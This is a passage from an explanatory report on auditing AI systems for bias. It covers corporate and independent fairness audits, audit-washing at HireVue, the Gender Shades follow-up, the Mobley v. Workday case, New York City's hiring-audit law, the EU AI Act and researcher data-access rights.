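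Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave staff a different account. He wrote that Gebru and her co-authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks for a review, and had submitted it without waiting for an answer. He said reviewers then found that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru said she would leave unless Google met conditions that included naming everyone he had consulted, and Google accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. She had asked to discuss a leaving date after her holiday, and Google cut off her email before she got back.

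The two accounts of the timing can both be true, because telling colleagues about a paper is different from submitting it for formal review. Dean's criticism of the content is harder to accept. The draft that MIT Technology Review obtained had 128 references and did mention work on smaller models and on measuring bias, though it argued this work had not gone far enough. Another Google researcher, Nicolas Le Roux, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of the literature review. An academic conference later accepted the paper.

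Google confirmed in February 2021 that it had dismissed Mitchell, citing breaches of its code of conduct and security policies (Fortune, 2021). It also ended its inquiry into Gebru's exit but declined to say what it had found, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). Dean promised a clearer process for approving papers. Bloomberg (2021) noted that he did not say whether the ethics team could criticise technology in Google's own products.

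The dispute was about a research paper, so it is not evidence that Google suppressed a failed audit. The ethics team also had some influence, and had helped persuade Google to limit a face-recognition service to identifying public figures for media customers it had vetted. But Google's managers decided which criticism its researchers could publish, and an internal auditor would also need their permission to publish.

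### Hired auditors and audit-washing

Many companies avoid hiring an auditor because of what one might find. Cathy O'Neil, who founded the auditing firm ORCAA, says in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that lawyers worry about losing "plausible deniability" if an audit exposes a problem the company can't fix. The companies that do hire auditors may therefore be the ones that expect to pass.

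The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* defines audit-washing as the use of an inadequate audit to give false assurance that a company complies with norms or laws. The best-documented accusation of audit-washing is against HireVue, whose software scores job candidates from recorded interviews and games. HireVue hired the auditor ORCAA in 2020, and in January 2021 it announced ORCAA's conclusion that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

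That sentence comes from ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), but ORCAA also wrote that this was "not a comprehensive audit". The audit covered one use of one product, ready-made tests for early-career candidates. ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, a customer and advocates for minority and neuro-atypical candidates, then agreed with the company on a list of remedies. It did not examine the code or training data, and it relied on HireVue's account of which remedies were in place.

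HireVue replied that it had made the report public, that its press release specified the limited scope, and that ORCAA had asked to study a single use. VentureBeat found that readers had to sign a legal agreement to see the report, so it was only partly public. HireVue's chief data scientist also called the chosen use "representative", but ORCAA wrote that the use was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business and that it had encouraged HireVue to pick a difficult case.

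The accusation applies more to HireVue's publicity than to the audit itself, which led to at least one useful discovery. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because they contained too little speech, and the share differed between ethnic groups. Minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know." HireVue responded by letting the algorithm score short answers too, which closed the gap in how often videos went to a human. Whether this helped those candidates depends on how the algorithm scores short answers. If it gives them low marks, minority candidates would be rejected more often instead of being sent to a human more often.

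Brookings contrasts this with an audit of pymetrics, the vendor in the study of shared rejections. Researchers at Northeastern University examined the company's source code and data and tested seven models, some chosen at random. They received their funding before they had results, and they kept the right to publish. They found that the company's process for building models met the legal standard, but they did not disclose bias statistics for the finished models.

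Even this much better audit could easily have missed the kind of problem found later by the study of four million applications. That study found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of the positions it tested for it. If the same share of models were faulty and the auditors had chosen all seven at random, they would have had a 46% chance (0.8938^7) of choosing no faulty model.

An auditor hired by a company can also criticize it harshly and still change little. Laura Murphy, previously an official at the American Civil Liberties Union, led an audit of Facebook's effect on civil rights, which the company ordered in 2018. The final report, published in 2020, called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook's chief operating officer promised to adopt more of the proposals but not all of them, and the auditors could not enforce the rest. The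 German Marshall Fund sees a risk of audit-washing here, even though the auditors were independent, because no standard defined what counted as passing or failing.

No agreed method yet lets a customer compare one hired auditor's approval with another's. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 publications on auditing whole AI systems rather than models alone, and found that nearly two-thirds proposed or discussed an approach without applying an existing one. Voluntary audits are rare, and a legal requirement does not guarantee many more. Gerchick (2025) found public reports under New York City's hiring law for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

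### Outsiders and the law

Outside auditors can choose what to test and publish what they find, but their tests can break a product's terms of service. A researcher who creates accounts for fictional job-seekers, for example, may violate a rule against false profiles. Inioluwa Deborah Raji told The Markup that auditors without access to a system's code have also risked breaking computer-access laws. The criminal risk in the United States is now smaller. Researchers who wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination brought *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), in which a federal court held that breaking a site's terms is not in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A company can still close the researcher's account or sue for breach of contract.

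In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked AI developers for two commitments. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue people who test a model in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour protects these testers' accounts from suspension. An independent body such as a university could decide who qualifies, to stop a company from admitting only friendly researchers.

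The second commitment could create a problem if researchers have to register, because the company would know which accounts belong to auditors. A safe harbour would be more useful for fairness audits if it also covered people who identify themselves only after the test.

Researchers also need somewhere to send their findings. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports of more than security bugs, and a shared centre that passes each report to every developer whose model may have the same flaw. Reporting works well for robustness failures because a developer can repeat a prompt and see the error. Fairness reports are harder to check because a difference in how a model treats one résumé under two names could be due to chance, and ruling that out can take hundreds of pairs.

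Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want to give independent auditors the access that internal teams have. They focus on developers of "frontier" systems, meaning those no more than a year behind the most capable, and define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess particular systems.
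- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information and less trust in the company's statements, and covers risks across the whole company. The proposal makes this the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

By this scale, no audit today could rule out the kind of manipulation shown in the experiments on false answers. The proposal would also stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and industry. An "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditing firm's accreditation. Like Longpre and colleagues, Brundage and colleagues support safe harbours, but only for auditors who follow established good practice. Several contributors work for organisations that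 test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if companies adopted the plan.

Fairness has no clear place in its four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. An unreliable model would fall under unintended behaviour, and a biased hiring model might too, since its errors harm other people. But an auditor could assess every category without comparing any two groups, so a company could reach AAL-2 without anyone examining its models' error rates by race.

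### Does publicity make companies improve?

Outsiders can't order a company to do anything, so their influence depends largely on embarrassing it. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested whether embarrassment works. In August 2018 they repeated the *Gender Shades* test on the three companies it had named and two others. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

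| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.52% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.10% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 16.97% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.50% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.37% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of learning the audit results, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft's software misclassified about 4 of the roughly 271 darker-skinned women in the test set, and Amazon's misclassified about 85. Overall error also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the gains did not come at other groups' expense.

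The argument that publicity caused the improvement holds only if the companies would not have improved as much anyway, their products improved outside the test, and Amazon and Kairos show what would have happened without publicity.

There is good evidence that the *Gender Shades* audit had some influence, since IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their updates. But the researchers had sent all three companies the results privately on 19 December 2017, more than seven weeks before the *New York Times* covered them. IBM released its new version 66 days after the private notice and only two weeks after the article. Two weeks is very little time to retrain and release a product, so IBM probably started before the article appeared. A private warning, with publication to follow, may have been enough to prompt the update. Face-analysis software was also improving quickly, and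 some of the gain would probably have come without any audit.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is supposed to address that last possibility, but the researchers tested those companies only once. Estimating the effect of being named requires subtracting the unnamed companies' improvement, which is unknown, from the named companies' improvement. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so Amazon's error rate in 2017 was probably no higher than 50%, which means it probably fell by no more than about 19 points. A drop that large would match IBM's improvement, but not the 30 points at Face++.

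The overall error rates are a little more informative. In 2018, Amazon's rate was 8.66% and Kairos's was 6.60%, closer to the named companies' rates in 2017 (6.2% to 12.1%) than to their rates in 2018 (about 0.5% to 4.4%). So the whole industry had not reached the new level by then. But the two unnamed companies were not a random sample. The researchers picked Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, which means it had also been exposed to some of the publicity.

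It is least certain whether the products improved outside the test. The researchers had not shared their photographs with anyone, so simple memorisation is unlikely. But they had described the set well enough for a company to rebuild it from parliamentary websites, and IBM tested its product on a replica. The improvement may not carry over to street photographs, or to face matching, where NIST found large gaps a year later.

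As part of this improvement, IBM built a more diverse set of training faces from photographs on the website Flickr, whose users had never agreed to have their faces used this way.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon rejected the 2019 results. Matt Wood, a manager at its cloud-computing business, objected that the researchers had tested gender labelling rather than face recognition, had used an outdated version of the software, and had ignored the 99% confidence threshold that Amazon recommended for police work. Wood reported that a newer version made no false matches at that threshold when Amazon tested it with similar photographs of parliamentarians and a million other faces.

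Buolamwini replied that the study was openly about gender labelling and had tested the version on sale at the time. She added that a company whose software is biased on one face task should not expect customers to assume its other face products are unbiased.

Amazon was right that face matching and gender labelling are different tasks, but for that reason its defence fails, since a test of face matching can't refute a finding about gender labels. The objection about versions is reasonable for a customer who wants to know how the current product performs, but it gives no reason to doubt the measurement from August 2018.

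Confidence thresholds can greatly lower a reported error rate. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its replica, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its model was at least 99% confident. Suppose a model labels 100 women and gets 17 wrong. If it is confident about only 75 of them, and 3 of those answers are wrong, the reported error rate falls to 4%, but the other 25 women no longer get an answer. Either figure can be useful if the company also reports how many people it left out. Raji and Buolamwini's method has a milder form of this problem, since they excluded photographs in which the software found no face.

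### Twitter's image cropping

Twitter's response to criticism was unusually open. The company cropped photo previews around the part of the image that a model predicted people would look at first. It had tested the model for bias before release and found none. In September 2020, users complained that when they posted pictures containing a white face and a Black face, the preview kept showing the white one.

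Twitter tested the model again and published the results in May 2021. In *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm*, Rumman Chowdhury, who led its machine-learning ethics team, reported a difference from demographic parity of 8% in favour of women over men and 4% in favour of white people over Black people. By then, Twitter had begun showing ordinary photographs uncropped in its phone app, and Chowdhury concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures.

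That August, Twitter released the code and offered prizes to anyone who could find further harms. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, won the $3,500 first prize by altering artificial faces step by step and showing that the model tended to rate faces as more noticeable when they were slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. Twitter had compared results by race and sex but had not checked for a preference for thin or young faces.

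Publicity worked in Twitter's case, but the fix was cheap, because Twitter could show the whole picture. Microsoft's fix in 2018 also gave its customers a more accurate product. Fairness in advert delivery costs money, and Meta applied its strongest correction only to housing adverts, where a legal settlement required it. Publicity is also less effective when a fault is hard to picture. Raji told The Markup that anyone can understand a photograph with the wrong label, while bias in an interest-rate formula attracts much less attention. Openness also doesn't necessarily last. Twitter dismissed most of Chowdhury's team in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company.

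### Limits on sales to police

In June 2020, during protests against racism and police violence in the United States, three companies restricted their face-recognition products. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition. Amazon barred police from using its software for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell its software to US police until Congress passed a law regulating the technology.

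The companies kept their limits after the protests ended, but with exceptions. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021, though its service terms apply the ban to criminal investigations and still allow police to search for missing people. Microsoft repeated its position in 2024, when it barred US police from using its hosted OpenAI models for face recognition. IBM's withdrawal was narrower than it sounded, since it won a British government contract in 2023 for a biometrics system that includes face matching.

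Publicity about error rates was probably only one cause, because the announcements came more than two years after *Gender Shades* and within days of one another during the protests. The effect on policing was limited, because US police can still buy face recognition from specialist firms, which have much less to lose from consumers' disapproval. In 2022 Microsoft went further and announced that it would stop offering software that infers gender from photographs. IBM had already left the market, so two of the three products in *Gender Shades* improved and then largely disappeared.

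### What system cards report

Developers of large language models now publish a system card for most major releases, describing the model's abilities, risks and test results. The system card developed from the 2020 audit framework's model card, which was supposed to describe how a model behaves for different demographic groups. Recent system cards give far more space to dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons than to how the model behaves for different groups.

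System cards that cover fairness tend to rely on a few standard tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports results on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of bias, and on a test of whether the model treats opposing political views alike. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (2025) also used BBQ. A typical BBQ question mentions an old man and a young man and asks which of them was bad with computers. In half the questions, the text does not contain the answer and the model should say so, which means a model that always replied "unknown" would score 100% on that half.

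Neither test measures how often a model recommends the same résumé under different names, how it judges people who write in African American English, or whether its voice version understands some accents less well. The experiments in earlier sections found gaps in all three areas. A company in Brazil or India also can't learn from a single average over many questions whether the model treats groups there fairly.

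Readers also have to trust the company's choice of tests. Brundage and colleagues point out that public documents rarely give exact test conditions, and that outsiders can't tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. OpenAI could easily improve some of this by repeating its study of names in ChatGPT for every major model and printing the rates for each group in the system card. An independent auditor could check the figures without publishing anyone's chats.

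## Legal duties and their enforcement

Publicity puts pressure on companies that consumers know, but most firms that sell hiring software don't sell to consumers. The law can apply to both, and it does so through four mechanisms, which differ in who has to act, who checks that they have, and what the consequences are if they haven't.

| Mechanism | Who must act | Who checks | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
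| Liability for discrimination (US) | The employer, and perhaps its software vendor | A court, once somebody sues | Back pay and court orders |
| Compulsory audits (New York City) | The employer | An independent auditor, then a city agency | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day |
| Product rules (EU AI Act) | Mainly the developer | Often the developer itself, then public authorities | Usually up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
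| Researchers' access (EU Digital Services Act) | Very large online platforms | National regulators and the European Commission | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

Only the first of these can make an unequal result unlawful in itself. New York's law requires employers to publish their results, and the EU's product rules require developers to look for bias before selling their products.

### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

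Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against job discrimination, covers unintended gaps as well as deliberate ones. Congress wrote the test for unintended gaps into the statute in 1991:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
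3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an alternative that would do less harm.

Suppose a screening model passes 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. When an applicant sues, the employer responds with a study showing that people with higher scores do the job better. The applicant then finds another version of the model that predicts performance equally well but passes 52% of Black applicants. If the employer knew about that version and refused to use it, the employer would probably lose the case.

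Machine learning makes the first step harder for applicants, because the employer and the vendor hold the records that would show a disparity. The second step may be harder for employers. If a model is trained to recognise people who resemble current staff, the employer would still have to show that this resemblance is related to job performance.

The third step may have become easier for applicants. D'Amour and colleagues found that one set of data and code can yield many equally accurate models. If such models also differ in how often they select each group, a developer could keep the one with the smallest gap with little downside. An employer can't lower the pass mark for one group, because the 1991 amendments also forbid adjusting test scores by race or sex.

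### The federal government steps back

On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritise disparate-impact enforcement. The EEOC then decided that by the end of September 2025 it would close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In a 2026 opinion, the Justice Department called the *Uniform Guidelines* unconstitutional.

Title VII remains in force, and applicants can still sue. But they now have to pay for lawyers and statisticians themselves, in cases where the defendant holds most of the evidence. State law matters more as a result. California, for example, adopted rules in 2025 that allow a company's testing for bias, or its failure to test, to count as evidence in a discrimination case.

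### Mobley v. Workday

Title VII applies to employers, so a software vendor can argue that it does not employ the people its product screens. Workday, whose hiring software is used by more than 11,500 organisations, made this argument after Derek Mobley sued it in 2023. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and been rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

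The US District Court for the Northern District of California let *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* go ahead in 2024. Federal employment discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers have handed it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates, even if the vendor's software does the rejecting.

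Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers using the tool don't know it does this, so they have not discriminated intentionally. If the vendor is not their agent, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. The ruling does not cover all software. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the decision.

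The EEOC had supported Mobley on this point in April 2024 (Cooley, *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, 2024), a year before federal policy changed. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency.

At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates. A hundred rejections are weaker evidence of discrimination than they may seem, because if each application had a 2% chance of leading to an interview, an applicant would fail 100 times in a row about 13% of the time (0.98^100) even without discrimination. Lin found that the rejections, their timing and the allegations about biased training data together supported a plausible claim.

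In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. In June 2026 she ruled that California's discrimination law can protect applicants in other states and countries, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software detects signs of disability, such as gaps in a work history, to proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday says that the claims are false and that its tools assess only qualifications. The California ruling could be as important as the one on agents, because it gives applicants outside the state a way to sue that does not depend on federal policy.

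More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and not to allow nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings.

Workday's best argument is that there is no single practice to judge, because two companies built the three features at issue and each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. The pymetrics study gives this argument some support. One vendor served all the positions tested, but only about a tenth of them showed adverse impact against Black applicants. This variation makes it necessary to test each position separately, and it also makes it harder for applicants to sue as one group.

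Two of Workday's other points reflect a lack of data more than how the software behaves. Workday notes that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the records Workday had to hand over contain no ages. This leaves a gap in the plaintiffs' evidence, but it does not suggest that older applicants did as well as younger ones. Workday also points out that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Most applications fail with or without the feature, so the relevant test is whether the difference in failure rates between older and younger applicants is larger at the 112 employers.

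### What New York City requires

A compulsory audit should in principle produce the numbers that Mobley's lawyers lack, though the audit New York City requires doesn't cover age or disability. The city's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website.

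The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and reports the ratios used in the four-fifths rule, which the city calls impact ratios. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though the employer might be breaking Title VII.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* also requires employers to tell candidates, at least ten business days before using the tool, which characteristics it will assess. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it.

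The definition makes the audit requirement easy for employers to avoid. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same model on the same applicants, and only one may need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

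### How few audits appeared

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits as a job-seeker would. Late in 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, most of which recruited Cornell University graduates. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

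These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without an audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be hiding a bad result, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Some evidence suggests that employers withhold bad results. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. Another employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began searching, without explaining why. Posting a low ratio gives a future plaintiff much of the evidence needed for the first step of a disparate-impact claim. The city could fine an employer at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500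 a year, for one continuous violation, and a lawsuit can cost far more.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found nine such ratios among 386 (2.3%).

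The two results are closer than they look because a full audit reports 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations of the two. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of audits would contain at least one ratio below that threshold.

Missing data are a more serious problem, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a of a group's n known applicants passed, and x applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate lies between

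a / (n + x) and (a + x) / (n + x)

Suppose 500 of 1,000 known Black applicants and 550 of 1,000 known white applicants pass, and the race of another 300 people is unknown. The reported ratio of Black to white pass rates is 0.91. If all 300 were Black, the ratio would be 0.70 if none of them passed and 1.12 if all of them did. Under this kind of extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share was 28%.

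The law's measure for tools that score applicants can also miss a gap between groups, because it compares the share of each group that scores above the median, while many employers interview only the top few applicants. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores, and one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 54% of the higher-scoring group and 46% of the lower-scoring group are above the median, a ratio of 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule. Among the top 10% of all applicants, the ratio is 0.70, so the tool would fail the rule if an employer interviewed only those applicants.

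Employers may pool their data with that of the same vendor's other customers, which can hide a gap at one employer, as it did at pymetrics. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue tools that appear to include results from the same analyses. Readers often can't tell how much of an employer's own hiring, if any, an audit covers. When there are too few real applicants, the law also allows "test data", which 16% of the reports used. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit didn't measure how the tool scores applicants.

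### The state's review of the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. Applicants can't complain about a tool if they don't know it assessed them, and the complaints they do make may not reach the department. When staff of New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

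The comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own workbook for such cases or asked the city's technology office for help.

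The department accepted most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement, backed by more money and staff. That prediction concerns the department's work in general, and the department must divide its attention between hiring software and the city's other consumer and workplace complaints.

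### The EU AI Act

New York's duty falls on the employer, who usually can't examine how the tool works, while the EU's AI Act puts the main duties on the developer. These duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for filtering job applications, placing targeted job adverts, scoring credit and identifying people remotely by their faces.

Article 10 requires training and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors. The developer must look for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and act to prevent and reduce them. For this purpose, it may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin under strict conditions. This addresses the problem of missing data that undermines New York's audits.

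Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, including resistance to errors in its inputs and to adversarial examples. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. If the developer later modifies the system substantially, the developer must assess it again.

None of these articles sets a numerical threshold. A developer whose model makes twice as many errors for one group as for another would have to argue that this is "appropriate", and the Act leaves the details to technical standards that European standards bodies are still writing. Developers of hiring tools also assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor, though a national authority can investigate later.

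The employer, as deployer, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and tell workers and applicants about it. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking CVs may also count as the provider of a high-risk system and so unintentionally take on all the developer's duties above.

Most of this does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, partly because the standards were late. In 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to a delay.

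| Start date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as inferring workers' emotions or scraping faces indiscriminately to build recognition databases |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

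A company selling CV-ranking software in Europe in December 2026 has no duty under the AI Act to check it for bias, although discrimination law still applies to the employers who use it.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Google, must already document how they trained and tested a model, including any methods they used to detect biases in the data. For the most capable models, they must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

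The power to evaluate matters most for testing, because it can extend to a model's source code as well as its answers. But these rules address fairness only marginally. The voluntary code of practice that most leading developers signed in 2025 names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but the code does not require them to publish error rates by accent or race.

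### Colorado and the fight over state laws

Colorado passed the closest American equivalent in 2024. The law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, and required deployers to carry out impact assessments. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

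The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. Instead, people will learn when an automated system helps make a decision about them, and if the decision is unfavourable, they can get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for a human review. These rights help with individual mistakes. But a person who gets an explanation won't learn from it that the system rejects their group more often, because that pattern shows only when many people's results are compared.

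The federal government has meanwhile tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but President Trump responded in December with an executive order that criticised Colorado's original law by name, set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that burden AI development. An executive order can't cancel a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, but the threat of lawsuits may discourage other states from passing AI laws.

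### Data for researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, LinkedIn and Google Search. Article 40 requires them to let qualified researchers use public data, such as posts and their view counts. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply for internal data.

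Researchers apply for a platform's internal data to a national regulator, which is Ireland's for most of the large platforms. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Their project must concern a systemic risk in the EU, which under the Act includes harm to the right to non-discrimination. If the regulator approves the application, it orders the platform to hand over the data. The platform can ask the regulator to change the order if it doesn't have the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets.

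This could let researchers answer questions that outsiders can't settle by buying adverts. A researcher could ask for the predicted click rates that Facebook used for job adverts, along with the viewers' sex, and check whether the predictions or the prices caused the skew. Because the regulator makes the request to the platform, the platform couldn't respond by closing the researcher's account.

The Commission has had to enforce the older right to public data. In October 2025 it made a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome, and that December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers. The right applies only to platforms. It gives no access to a hiring vendor's records, however many people the vendor screens, so a study like the one of pymetrics would still need the vendor's consent.

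### Should audits be compulsory?

The best argument for compulsory audits is that almost nobody collects the evidence without them, because companies fear what a voluntary audit might reveal. If every company has to conduct an audit, none is put at a disadvantage to its competitors by doing so. Claims Journal's report on Workday gives one possible reason lawsuits are scarce, which is that applicants don't know about the software. Applicants who do sue can find, as Mobley's lawyers did, that the records lack the one attribute they need.

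Much of this benefit depends on enforcement, as New York's experience shows. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and would reveal a low ratio. If the city fines one in 100 of the employers that skip it $100,000 each, skipping costs an average of $1,000. An employer that thinks only about money will skip the audit, while employers with good results will publish them as advertising.

Small employers can fairly object to the cost. Detecting a 5-point gap can take well over a thousand applicants per group, and a firm with 200 applicants a year would not have that many. It would either pay for a result that means little or rely on pooled data from companies that use the tool differently. This is a reason to place the duty on the vendor, which already holds the records of all its customers and could report each large employer separately. New York could not easily do that, because a city has limited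 authority over software companies based elsewhere.

Some employers responded to New York City's Local Law 144 by giving up their AI hiring tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that they did so even though the city was not enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools, but only for New York jobs. Whether applicants gained depends on what replaced the software, and the law does not require audits of human recruiters.

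A more serious objection is that a weak audit can falsely reassure people, leaving them worse informed than no audit would. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed tools when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Even a careful audit can miss a company that changes its model afterwards or falsifies its answers.

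The lack of agreed standards makes this worse. New York's definition divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no impact ratio can exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits reported at least one that did. If auditors don't agree on such a simple calculation, they are unlikely to agree on how to test a language model for dialect bias. Opponents conclude that regulators should wait for standards before making audits compulsory, as the EU has now done with its high-risk rules.

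But waiting has drawbacks too, and the worst faults in New York's audits can be fixed without new science. A law could require separate results for each large position, at the cut-off the employer actually uses, with the number of applicants of unknown race or sex beside every ratio. It could ban invented scores. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that employers file every audit with the regulator, in a standard format and in a public archive, so that nobody can quietly replace a bad one. Financial auditors follow far more detailed rules, which developed over decades when companies already had to publish accounts.
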